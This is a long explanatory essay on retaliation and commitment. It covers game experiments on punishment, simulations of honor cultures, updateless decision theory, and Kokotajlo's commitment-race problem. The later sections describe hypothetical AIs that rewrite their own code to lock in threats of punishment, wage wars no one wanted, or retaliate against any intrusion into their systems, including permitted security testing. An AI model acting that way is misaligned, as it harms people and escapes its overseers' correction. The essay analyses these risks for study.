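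In one experiment, students played a game in which two players competed for 50 points. If both deferred, each got 15. If only one challenged, that player took all 50. If both challenged, they fought, and the winner got 50 while the loser lost 100. In each round, a player could pay to arm, which raised the chance of beating an unarmed opponent from 50% to 75%. Each student played 35 rounds against a computer posing as five other people in the room. Two of these opponents always challenged, two always deferred, and one did some of each. The screen showed the student what the opponent had done to them in their last encounter.

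In the first experiment, with 109 students in the analysis, arming cost either 75 points (more than the prize) or 25. In the second, with 83 students, it cost 25 or 10. The table gives the estimated chance that a student challenged each kind of partner.

| Cost of arming | Partner deferred last time | Partner challenged last time |
|---|---|---|
| High (75), first experiment | 58% | 46% |
| Medium (25), first experiment | 73% | 70% |
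| Medium (25), second experiment | 60% | 55% |
| Low (10), second experiment | 85% | 70% |

Aggression deterred the students when arming was expensive and made no reliable difference at the medium cost, as Benard and colleagues had partly expected. It also deterred them at the low cost, which surprised the researchers. This seems to be mainly because cheap weapons made students much more willing to challenge partners who had deferred. Challenges to aggressive partners rose too, from 55% at the medium cost to 70% at the low cost, but that increase was smaller.

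Students did not challenge aggressive partners more than meek ones at any cost of arming, so the experiments found either deterrence or no effect, and no revenge. Still, the students fought often. A student who defers to a partner who is sure to challenge earns 0. A student who fights at even odds loses 25 points on average, and even an armed student facing an unarmed partner gains an average of only 12.5, minus the cost of arming. Fighting such a partner could therefore earn more than deferring only when arming cost 10, and then only by 2.5 points on average. Students who challenged aggressive partners half the time or more must have hoped that the partner would back down, or cared about something besides points.

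Students were less likely to challenge partners with a record of having armed recently, no matter how much arming cost. This suggests that a visible ability to do harm deters more reliably than past belligerence.

However, the aggressive partners challenged everyone, including students who had always deferred to them, so they were not retaliating. The experiments therefore measure whether belligerence wins concessions, which is closer to extortion than to deterring attacks. Benard and colleagues also point out that a game about points may not arouse the moral outrage that drives revenge elsewhere.

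### When the person punished can hit back

Economists usually study punishment with a game in which four players each receive 20 units and decide how many to put in a common pool. Every unit in the pool pays 0.4 to each player, so contributing a unit loses the giver 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Contributions normally fall as players notice others free riding. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), contributions stayed high when players could pay to reduce one another's earnings.

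The people punished in that experiment could not retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage after the punishment in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return. Sixty students played this version, some in fixed groups and some with new partners every round, and 24 others played with punishment but no counter-punishment. In the tenth and last round, average contributions out of 20 were as follows:

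| | No punishment | Punishment without reply | Punishment with reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | 1.8 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Fixed groups | 0.1 | 12.5 | 2.7 |

The players retaliated after 25% of punishments among strangers and 30% in fixed groups. In the fixed groups, 85% of this retaliation was at least as heavy as the original punishment. This made people punish less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though there was more free riding to punish. Punishment also worked less well. About 30% of punished players raised their contributions, both among strangers and in fixed groups, compared with 78% and 89% in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. One student handed out 77 points of punishment to his group without raising its contributions, and by the end he had cut his own contributions.

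In nine of ten rounds, strangers earned less than they had without punishment, and fixed groups did in six. In the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) concludes that people hit back partly for strategic reasons and partly from a desire to return the harm.

Deterrence worked in these results, in a sense, but it protected the free riders. Would-be punishers weigh the risk of counter-retaliation just as the dishonest supplier weighs the risk of a lawsuit. A readiness to retaliate whatever the consequences protects anyone who has it, including people who deserve to be punished.

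The effect may depend on the players being unable to talk. Andrighetto and colleagues compared a similar game with earlier ones that did not allow counter-retaliation, and did not find that counter-retaliation lowered cooperation. Communication raised both contributions and earnings, whether or not people could counter-retaliate.

*Winners Don't Punish*, by Dreber, Rand and colleagues, examines how punishing affects the punisher in a simpler game. In the study, 104 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. A player could cooperate by paying 1 unit to give the other 2, or 3 in some sessions, or defect by taking 1 unit from the other. In half of the sessions, players had a third option of paying 1 unit to make the other lose 4. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

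Adding the option to punish raised cooperation from 21% of decisions to 52% when cooperation was worth 2, and from 43% to 60% when it was worth 3. Players chose to punish only 6% to 8% of the time, so the threat of punishment probably accounted for much of the increase. But average earnings did not change significantly, because losses from punishment offset the gains from extra cooperation. The players who punished most earned the least, and in one set of sessions the top five earners never punished.

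To check whether the winners had merely been lucky enough to meet cooperative partners, Dreber and colleagues looked only at what players did just after a partner had defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish. Punishment usually failed to bring cooperation back and sometimes set off a round of mutual punishment that ruined both players.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that this result follows from the design, because two players can already keep each other honest by withholding cooperation, and a more expensive penalty can only reduce their earnings. In a larger group, withholding cooperation hurts the honest members along with the free rider, so targeted punishment can be useful. The objection limits the finding to pairs, but many of the dealings an agent might want to protect are between two parties. For example, a customer who trades regularly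 with a supplier can stop ordering.

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) tested whether punishment works better when a strong player uses it on a weak one, and found that it did not. A defector was most likely to start cooperating if the partner cooperated. Punishing the defector as well did not make cooperation more likely, and in some circumstances it made the punished player more likely to defect and retaliate.

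Withholding cooperation can be effective even against an extortioner. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with opponents who followed either a generous strategy or one designed to take an unfair share of any gains. The extortioners earned more than each person they played but less than the generous opponents earned. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, and this refusal reduced their own earnings somewhat but reduced the extortioners' earnings more.

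None of these studies tests the main argument for a retaliation commitment, which is that onlookers learn of it. Dreber and colleagues gave each student a new partner who knew nothing of the student's past, and Nikiforakis changed the players' labels every round, so a punisher could influence only the person punished or people who could not identify the punisher later. The experiments are good evidence about how much a retaliator loses when the other side can strike back, but they provide little evidence about the value of a reputation for retaliating.

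### Errors, forgiveness and escalation

The winners in the experiment by Dreber and colleagues played something like tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat is about the mildest form of retaliation, but it still works badly when players make mistakes.

Suppose two players earn 3 each in a round when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Two tit-for-tat players who never make a mistake earn 3 each every round. If one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating because the other had just cooperated. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 a round.

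This continues until somebody slips again. The second accident is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both players defecting, and a further accident returns them from mutual defection to taking turns. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter both defecting. The average is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Making errors rarer only delays the decline, because the players also need errors to return to cooperation. Two harsher players who each answer a single defection by defecting forever would earn about 1 a round after the first error.

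Forgiveness prevents most of the losses from accidental defections. If each player overlooks one defection in three at random and cooperates anyway, an accident sets off only a short run of mistaken retaliation. When players slip once in every 100 moves, each earns about 2.97 a round, which recovers 96% of what tit-for-tat lost. With one slip in every 20 moves, they still earn 2.86.

With these payoffs, one in three is also the highest rate of forgiveness that doesn't reward cheating. A player who defects once on purpose gains 2 in that round, by earning 5 instead of 3. In the next round they face a two-in-three chance of retaliation that would lower their payoff by 3, an expected loss of 2, so they break even. If the other player forgave half of all defections, occasional cheating would be profitable. The right rate of forgiveness is therefore the highest that keeps cheating unprofitable,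 which is well above zero.

In this game a player can only defect or cooperate, so retaliation cannot grow. Where it can, it grows quickly even if each reply is only a little harsher than the blow it answers. If each reply is 1.5 times as hard as the last blow, the tenth is about 58 times as hard as the original. The original blow and the ten replies together do 171 times the harm of the original, compared with 11 times if each reply had been equal. If each reply is 0.8 times as hard as the last blow, the tenth is about a tenth as hard as the original, and the total harm can never exceed five times that of the original, however long the exchange lasts.

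A disproportionate reply starts this sequence only if the other side retaliates in the same way. If the other side is meek, the victim may need to reply only once. But two agents that have both committed to disproportionate retaliation will keep retaliating, because neither policy includes a stopping point.

People may escalate even when they are trying to be fair. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that measured the force. They told each person to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew the other's instructions. A motor began with a light press of 0.25 newtons. The force rose significantly in all six pairs, by an average of 38% each turn, and after eight turns it was about 14 times its starting level.

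To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested 12 more people alone. When people tried to match a force the motor had just applied by pressing on their left finger with their right, they consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled how hard the motor pressed. The researchers proposed that the brain predicts what its own movements will feel like and subtracts part of the sensation, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. According to Scientific American, three experiments with similar games over seven years found that people discount the sensation of their own actions.

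Each person in such an exchange sincerely thinks the other hit harder. A rule of strict proportion would not stop the escalation, because both sides would believe they were obeying it. With a bias of 38%, people would have to aim at no more than 72% of the blow they received for the exchange to die down. The joystick result suggests that a program that read the force from an instrument would not share this bias. But few injuries come with such a measurement, and an agent that slightly overestimated the harm done to it would escalate in the same way.

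### Retaliators in a simulated society

Simulations can include the spread of reputation through a community, which the experiments left out. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, Nowak and colleagues placed agents on a grid of 10,000 cells and linked each agent to its neighbors and to an occasional distant contact. Every agent has a strength, which it needs to survive, and a reputation, which is all that other agents can see. The simulation starts with equal numbers of four types. Aggressive agents attack those who look weaker. Honor agents always fight back, even against a stronger attacker. Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and otherwise give in. Interest agents call the police.

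Both sides lose strength in a fight, and the loser loses more. Fighting back improves an agent's reputation even if it loses, while giving in damages its reputation and calling the police damages it even more. If the police come, the attacker loses more strength than it would by losing a fight. If they don't, the caller suffers. An agent whose strength falls too low dies, and its replacement usually copies the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts.

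Nowak and colleagues ran 55,000 simulations, varying how often the police came when called and how much strength an agent needed to survive. When the police were unreliable, honor agents survived even in very harsh environments. When the police came more than half the time, honor agents almost disappeared, even in mild environments, and so did aggressive agents. Rational and interest agents replaced them.

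When the police were weak, no type stayed dominant. In a run where the police came 5% of the time, aggressive agents first spread by preying on those who gave in or called for help. Clusters of honor agents then formed at the edges of the aggressive areas, grew into them and nearly wiped out the aggressors. With few attackers left, rational agents gradually replaced the honor agents, presumably because rational agents avoided fights they were likely to lose. Few agents were then left who would stand up to an attacker, so aggression returned and the cycle repeated. Nowak and colleagues compare this cycle to the rise and fall of predator and prey populations.

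When the researchers removed the honor agents in a further test, aggressive agents took over completely wherever the police were weak. In another test, the researchers kept the honor agents but froze their reputations at the starting level, and the honor agents died out. Their readiness to fight helped them only if potential attackers could learn of it, as the attacker's condition for holding back implies.

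This is the clearest case so far in which costly retaliation protects a population as well as the individual, because rational and interest agents also do better once honor agents have beaten back the aggressors. But the protection depends on the rules of the simulation. A fight ends after one exchange, so nobody avenges a defeat. Honor agents never hit the wrong target, and losing a fight bravely always helps an agent's reputation. The model therefore leaves out counter-retaliation and mistaken retaliation, which caused most of the harm in the experiments and in the calculation about errors. It also doesn't show that real honor cultures arose this way, although Nowak and colleagues find that people have less confidence in their police and courts in countries whose constitutions mention honor more.

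A later model by an overlapping team includes feuds. *The Importance of Being Unearnest*, by Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, simulates agents who differ in how ready they are to cooperate and to punish. Strong reciprocators, who cooperate and punish, do well with one another because both cooperate. They get into feuds with agents who cheat and also punish, since each side answers the other's punishment and every round harms both. Opportunists, who cheat when they can, avoid such feuds by cooperating with strong reciprocators just enough to escape punishment. The presence of opportunists allows strong reciprocators to spread.

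An agent that is ready to retaliate therefore loses little when cheats back down but a lot when they hit back, much as stubborn victims did best against thieves who could learn. Hernandez and colleagues also found that severe punishment can backfire on a society by favoring opportunists, who cooperate only as far as they must, over more generous agents who would have cooperated without a threat. A later section describes how language models behave in similar games.

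### Why a society can get stuck

In the simulation, retaliation fades when it stops being useful, but real codes of honor can last much longer. *Honor and Violence* (Thrasher and Handfield, 2018) explains why, using two models that treat violence as a costly signal to others.

The model of revenge is essentially the chain-store game with a few unusual players, in this case tough families. Most families are weak, but they retaliate so that outsiders can't tell them from the tough ones. In this model, a family has honor as long as it hasn't been proven weak, so nearly every family can look honorable even if few are tough.

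This also explains why families in a feud take turns. Once the injured family has retaliated, its own standing is safe and the other family's is in doubt, so it is the other family's turn to act. Thrasher and Handfield expect such a feud to last a long time but not necessarily to grow more violent. Within each family, the avenger takes the risk while everyone shares the protection, so families need rules that shame anyone who fails to retaliate. Those rules make the family more dangerous to offend, which gives it more reason to keep them.

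Their second model concerns violence within a family, such as the killing of a woman whose relatives accuse her of breaking sexual rules. Thrasher and Handfield think the killers are partly trying to show other families that their remaining daughters are suitable brides. The model applies when a scandal has put another daughter's marriage in doubt. The punishment works as a signal because the family loses so much by it that only a family expecting no further scandals would find it worthwhile.

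These invented numbers illustrate the model. Marriage is worth 1 to a family whose daughter follows the rules and 0.6 to a family whose daughter does not, because that marriage may later fail. Sending the signal lowers a family's payoff by 0.8, so only the first kind of family sends it. The groom's family gets 1 from a bride who follows the rules, 0 from one who does not, and 0.5 from declining the match.

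| Share of brides who follow the rules | Signal expected? | Groom's family | Bride's family, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30% | Yes | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 90% | No | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.95 | 0.18 |

When only 30% of brides follow the rules, no groom's family accepts a match without the signal, and both sides gain a little from having it. When 90% do, grooms' families would accept everyone if nobody expected a signal. They then gain 0.05 from the custom, while brides' families lose 0.78. Still, no family can drop the custom alone, because others would take that as a sign that the family had something to hide. These figures leave out the harm to the victim, so an arrangement in which families murder their own members can appear beneficial.

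Thrasher and Handfield analyze this trap for violence within the family, so applying it to revenge extends their argument. But in the revenge model and in Otto's model of honor, too, the first family to stop retaliating looks weak, even if thieves have become rare.

Codes of revenge form faster than they disappear. Thrasher and Handfield cite American prisons, which grew in the twentieth century until inmates could no longer all know one another. Gangs soon took over protection, with codes of revenge much like those of feuding clans. In the American South, by contrast, a code that settlers brought from Britain has outlasted the conditions that produced it. Footbinding in China suggests how people can abandon such a custom. Families kept it up because they thought their daughters could not marry without it, and it collapsed very quickly when reformers worked to get families to change together.

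## Updateless agents and the race to commit first

An updateless agent calculates which policy looked best in advance, whereas a family in an honor culture takes its policy from its neighbors and can't easily drop it. The agent's calculation sometimes favors retaliating at a loss, but only when potential attackers can predict the retaliation fairly well and few of them have already committed to attacking regardless.

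### How an updateless agent picks a policy

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this kind of agent in 2009 in an online post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai notes that an AI's decision procedure is a program that may run in several places, including the computer of somebody trying to predict the AI. Given the same input, the program returns the same output everywhere, so the AI in effect chooses for all those places at once. Dai's agent picks the output with the best results overall, even if another output would be better in the place where the agent is.

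In Dai's example, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000, but only if it forecast that the AI would have paid on heads. Once the predictor asks for money, the AI knows that the coin landed heads, so paying gains it nothing. But an AI that starts with $100 ends up with $5,050 on average if its policy is to pay, and with $100 if its policy is to refuse. Dai's agent therefore pays, as long as the forecast depends enough on its choice. With these sums, a predictor that is right 51% of the time is accurate enough.

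This version chose an output for each input separately. According to the LessWrong wiki's page on *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai noticed that it sometimes failed to coordinate, and revised it. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out a procedure that chooses a whole policy at once. A policy is a complete set of instructions for what to do after each thing the agent might observe. The agent lists every possible policy, calculates the average result of each, and keeps the best. From then on, it looks up its response in that policy.

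Suppose the customer in the deposit example is an agent of this kind. The deposit is $500, and a lawsuit would cost the supplier $1,000 and the customer $800. The customer will see the supplier either return the deposit or keep it, and can sue or not sue in each case, which makes four policies. If the supplier forecasts perfectly and then does whatever pays best, they turn out as follows:

| Customer's policy | Supplier's best response | Customer's result |
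|---|---|---|
| Never sue | Keep the deposit | −$500 |
| Sue only if the supplier keeps the deposit | Return it | $0 |
| Sue only if the supplier returns the deposit | Keep it | −$500 |
| Always sue | Keep it | −$1,300 |

The customer adopts a policy of suing only if the supplier keeps the deposit, and never has to sue. All of the policy's value comes from deterring suppliers who predict the lawsuit and would otherwise steal the deposit. The last row illustrates Myerson's point that a threat deters only people who can avoid the punishment by behaving well.

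If someone steals the deposit anyway, the agent sues at a loss, which it accepted in advance because it expected the commitment to prevent other thefts.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a closely related theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer, and takes into account everything that depends on that answer, including other people's forecasts of it. In an example they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveler dying in the desert and offers a ride to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. An agent that will pay gets the ride, but the driver leaves an ordinary agent to die, because it would gain nothing by paying once it was safely in town and so can't honestly promise to pay.

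Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action in advance, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. In an arrangement like Schelling's, the customer would then not need the $1,000 bond, and there would be no bondholder who could agree to cancel the contract.

The usual objection is that once the deposit is gone, suing only loses money. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this reasoning changes the agent's decision while holding the forecast of it fixed. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to a sum while arithmetic stays the same. The reply is reasonable if the supplier did forecast the decision. But they admit that nobody has a satisfactory method for working out what depends on a decision procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An agent deciding whether to commit to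 retaliation faces this problem because it has to know how far attackers' expectations depend on what it would do.

Retaliation is also a harder case than the ride to town. The traveler pays $1,000 to protect a life they value at $1,000,000, while the customer pays $800 to protect only $500. The traveler also pays after the driver has forecast correctly, whereas the customer has to pay only if the supplier forecast wrongly or made no forecast.

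### When the forecast is poor or missing

Suppose the supplier can predict whether a customer would sue, but only some of the time, and is equally accurate about both kinds of customer. A customer who would sue loses $1,300 whenever the supplier wrongly expects no lawsuit. A customer who would never sue loses $500 whenever the supplier predicts correctly, and keeps the deposit whenever the supplier wrongly expects a lawsuit.

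| Supplier's accuracy | Average result if the customer never sues | Average result if the customer sues over a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$250 | −$650 |
| 70% | −$350 | −$390 |
| 90% | −$450 | −$130 |
| 99% | −$495 | −$13 |

The policy of suing is better once the supplier is right more than 72% of the time. In general, if the attack does harm *h* and retaliating costs the victim *c*, the forecaster's accuracy has to exceed

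(*h* + *c*) / (2*h* + *c*).

If the lawsuit cost the customer $5,000 instead of $800, the supplier would have to be right about 92% of the time. But the traveler in the desert should be the kind of person who pays even if the driver's predictions are barely better than chance. So an argument based on excellent predictors and promises that cost little to keep doesn't necessarily apply to expensive retaliation against ordinary people.

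If the supplier can't see the policy, the updateless agent doesn't sue. Suppose the supplier keeps half of all deposits regardless of whose they are. A policy of suing then costs the customer an extra $400 on average and prevents nothing. If the agent could tell which thieves study their victims, it would retaliate only against those.

The agent also has to distinguish real dependence from coincidence. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world happen to be pink, repainting one does not affect the other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an extortioner who predicts well and never lies. The extortioner writes to a homeowner demanding $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. Everyone who pays has a termite-free house, but paying does not get rid of any termites, so Yudkowsky and Soares's agent refuses to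 pay.

It is easy to make the same mistake about deterrence. Suppose large firms often sue, and suppliers rarely cheat them because the suppliers want repeat orders. Customers who sue would then lose their deposits less often, but a small customer who started suing would be no safer.

Finally, the supplier may have committed to keeping the deposit whatever the customer does. Against such a supplier, a policy of suing raises the customer's loss from $500 to $1,300. If more than about 38% of suppliers have made this commitment, the policy is worse than never suing, even if every other supplier forecasts perfectly.

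A supplier might commit to keeping the money no matter what, for the same reason that the customer commits to suing. A customer who predicts this and responds sensibly never adopts the policy of suing. Each side wants the other to adapt to its policy.

### A game of Chicken

Game theorists study this conflict with a game called Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose each of two agents can hold firm or yield. If both yield, each gets 3. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both hold firm, each gets −10.

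An agent that visibly commits to holding will get 4 from any uncommitted rival, because the rival prefers 1 to −10. But some rivals may already be committed to holding too. If their share is *q*, committing earns an average of

4(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 4 − 14*q*.

An agent that stays uncommitted gets 3 from other uncommitted agents, if both yield, and 1 from committed ones. Its average is

3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*.

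Committing is better only if 4 − 14*q* is greater than 3 − 2*q*, which means *q* must be below 1/12, or about 8%.

| Share of rivals already committed | Commit | Stay uncommitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 8.3% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100% | −10.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold is low because an agent gains only 1 from a successful commitment, while a clash with another committed agent leaves it 11 worse off than yielding would. More destructive threats lower the threshold, so fewer agents can benefit from making them. If each side lost 100 in a clash instead of 10, committing would be worthwhile only if fewer than one rival in 100 had done so.

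If agents committed one at a time and could all see how many others had done so, they would stop when about one in 12 was committed. Everyone would then average 2.8 instead of 3. The loss is much larger if many agents commit at once, each believing that hardly anyone else has. If half of them did, the population's average would be −0.5.

If *q* is fixed, an agent does best by looking first and committing only against rivals who haven't committed, since it earns 4 from them and 1 from the others. But *q* isn't fixed if rivals can forecast this policy. They know the agent will yield to any commitment it sees, so they commit before it looks, and it gets 1 every time. Committing blindly is better than that as long as fewer than 3 rivals in 14, about 21%, have already committed without looking themselves.

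### The commitment race

In a 2019 online post, *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described how this can turn into a race. The post is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who would probably give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

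Which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time, so an agent can fall behind by thinking. If it works out that its rival will hold firm, it has a reason to yield, and a rival that can predict this reasoning has a reason to hold firm. To avoid this, the agent may commit before it has thought the matter through. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. Where agents can observe each other's reasoning, they can't bluff, and Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is constant.

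In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves so that they will heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Years later they meet, each makes a demand that the other regards as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war that neither wants.

The disagreement could be over two respectable definitions of a fair bargain, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose the AIs have 100 units of computing power to divide. The first can use all of it, and the second can use at most 50 units. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each AI 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first gets about 67 units and the second about 33. If the first AI thinks it is entitled to 67 and the second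 thinks it is entitled to 50, their claims add up to 117 units, more than the 100 available. Both have committed to punish extortion, and each will conclude that the other is attempting it, even though neither is.

Better evidence would not prevent this kind of mistaken retaliation, because each AI knows exactly what the other has done but they disagree about whether it was wrong.

Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous might not see the war coming, because the pressure to commit early pushes AIs to do so while they are still inexperienced, when they may not be as wise as people are. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and notes how badly this could have gone if she had been able to commit to it. Humans rarely fight costly wars over threats, but AIs might do so more often. People can't bind themselves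 for life by deciding to, whereas an AI could do it by changing its code, and others might find its commitment easier to believe. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than any human, and care less about their reputations.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one. It has not yet happened between advanced AIs, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives. But this reasoning shows a serious flaw in a simple design for retaliation commitments. If an owner tells an AI to punish all bullying and leaves it to define "bullying" early on, the AI takes a large risk in order to commit first.

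### Why being updateless does not end the race

An updateless agent is not at risk of regretting its policy in the way that an ordinary agent is, but it still faces a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage, so a world of updateless agents could still have races to commit first. Each agent has to decide, earlier than an ordinary agent would, how far its actions should depend on what it learns about the others. Letting its actions depend on a rival's commitment can avoid a clash but gives the rival control over it, while ignoring the commitment prevents this kind of control but risks a clash.

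An updateless agent decides using its prior, the beliefs it held before learning anything about its situation. Agents with different or mistaken priors can therefore clash even though each follows its policy perfectly. In Chicken, an agent that thinks 5% of rivals are committed expects to earn 3.3 by committing and 2.9 otherwise, so it commits. If it meets another agent that made the same estimate, both get −10. If it meets one that thought 20% were committed, the more cautious agent yields and gets 1. Agents that expect few committed rivals thus gain at the expense of more cautious agents but do badly against each other.

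Learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use doesn't help an agent. A rival can still exploit that decision if it depends on the facts, and if it doesn't, the agent might as well have made it in advance.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. A stronger Go program is more likely to beat a given human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents could get better at coordinating, but they would also get better at securing a larger share at the other's expense.

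Another danger is that an agent may fix its prior before it has thought of an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post on this problem, notes that agents known to be updateless have an advantage in a commitment race. This could push early AIs to become updateless hastily, in a form that handles new ideas badly. For example, an AI might commit to retaliating against every intrusion into its systems before learning that security researchers sometimes break in with permission.

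An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI agents interacting, shows how easily agents with different conventions can fail to coordinate. The researchers trained one language model on American rules for letting an emergency vehicle through, which tell drivers to move right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. On the same simulated road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both models had the same goal, whereas agents that disagree about what is fair would have conflicting interests as well as conflicting conventions. On the other hand, the models were simple by current standards and could not discuss what to do.

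### The case that capable agents would avoid such clashes

Some people who work on these theories think that only foolish agents would get caught in a commitment race. Their best argument is that an agent can make threats unprofitable without refusing every one. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless he gets $6. The other thinks $5 is fair. If she accepts his demand with a probability slightly below 5/6, he gets a little less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for $5. If she treats every demand above $5 this way, committing earlier doesn't help him.

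The same method works in Chicken. If an agent holds firm against a committed rival one time in 14 and otherwise yields, the rival averages exactly 3, the same as if both had yielded. At any higher rate, the rival loses by committing. The agent's own average against a committed rival falls from 1 to 0.2, but few rivals will commit against it if they can forecast its policy. The agent loses much less this way than by always holding firm, and two such agents rarely crash if they misjudge each other.

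This argument assumes the rival will respond to incentives, which it may not. An agent that committed long ago, believing that nearly everyone gives in, won't necessarily revise its policy when it meets someone who doesn't. It might even have committed to punishing those who refuse. Refusing with a small probability limits the damage from such agents but doesn't prevent it, and the two sides still have to roughly agree on which demands are greedy.

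Defenders of updatelessness also argue that a properly designed updateless agent has no reason to fear learning, because it will respond to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. This corrects a common misconception, but the trade-off remains. The earlier self still had to decide which responses would be wise, and it could have been wrong.

Another proposal is for agents to be updateless about what they observe but not about what they work out by reasoning. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it could still keep a promise to the driver in the desert. But a rival that doesn't follow the same rule might exploit the agent by committing first and letting it reason its way to yielding.

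There are also practical reasons for optimism. Real AI systems will probably not start out as purely calculating as the agents in Kokotajlo's post. They learn from human writing, which is full of people who resist bullies, keep their word and split things evenly. The more agents behave this way, the less a would-be bully gains by committing, as the Chicken calculation shows. Committing to aggression on a hunch is also very risky, and agents that guess wrong may not last long. But the opposite could happen, with cautious agents losing most of their resources to bullies.

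The argument that clashes are inevitable and the argument that intelligence guarantees their absence both seem weak. Some who expect capable agents to cope admit that they can describe a good solution in particular games but cannot derive it from a general theory. An AI can lower the risk by delaying the commitments that depend most on its beliefs about its rivals, an option the next section discusses along with surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns in a 2026 research agenda that AIs or the people directing them may lock in commitments that rule out such remedies.

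### When agents can read each other's code

Forecasting would be easiest if agents could read each other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another, and no player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. When the game is played once, both players normally defect. Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Both players then earn 3. If one switches to a program that defects, the other program detects the difference and defects as well, so the switcher earns only 1. This threat of retaliation doesn't depend on reputation, or on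 anyone ever carrying it out.

Such a program is too fragile for practical use, because a stray space in the other program's text would make it defect. A program could instead run the other program, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. One solution is to cooperate unconditionally in a small share of cases, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. Two programs that do this always cooperate, after an average of about 20 layers of simulation. Against a program that always defects, such a program scores an average of 0.95 and the defector scores 1.2, so defecting gains little.

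Readable code helps an agent deter attacks. The supplier can see that the customer will sue, so *p* in the attacker's condition is close to 1 without a costly first lawsuit to prove it. The supplier can also see that the customer won't sue over an honest delay, which gives the supplier a reason to behave well.

But an attacker can read the exceptions too. If the agent ignores losses under $50, a thief will take $49 as often as possible. If it forgives accidents, the code may show which kinds it forgives. An extortioner can check whether the agent gives in to threats before spending anything on one. An agent might want to reveal that it retaliates but hide when it doesn't, but then others can't verify that it will leave them alone.

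Readable code also doesn't determine how players divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates at random half the time if the other player always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. The other player averages 1.5 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so an ordinary agent accepts, and the first player averages 4. This is extortion, and it works because the victim can read the program and see that the threat is genuine. If both players submit such programs, they both defect and earn 1 because neither program always cooperates, so each player tries to commit first by submitting its program before the other.

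Nobody can yet read most AI agents in this way. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, and inspecting them doesn't reveal a list of conditions for retaliating. Even if an agent's program were readable, the other side would have to trust that the agent was actually running it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes many existing results on transparency and commitment as still theoretical, and treats practical ways of establishing trust as an open problem.

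### Threats that nobody can call off

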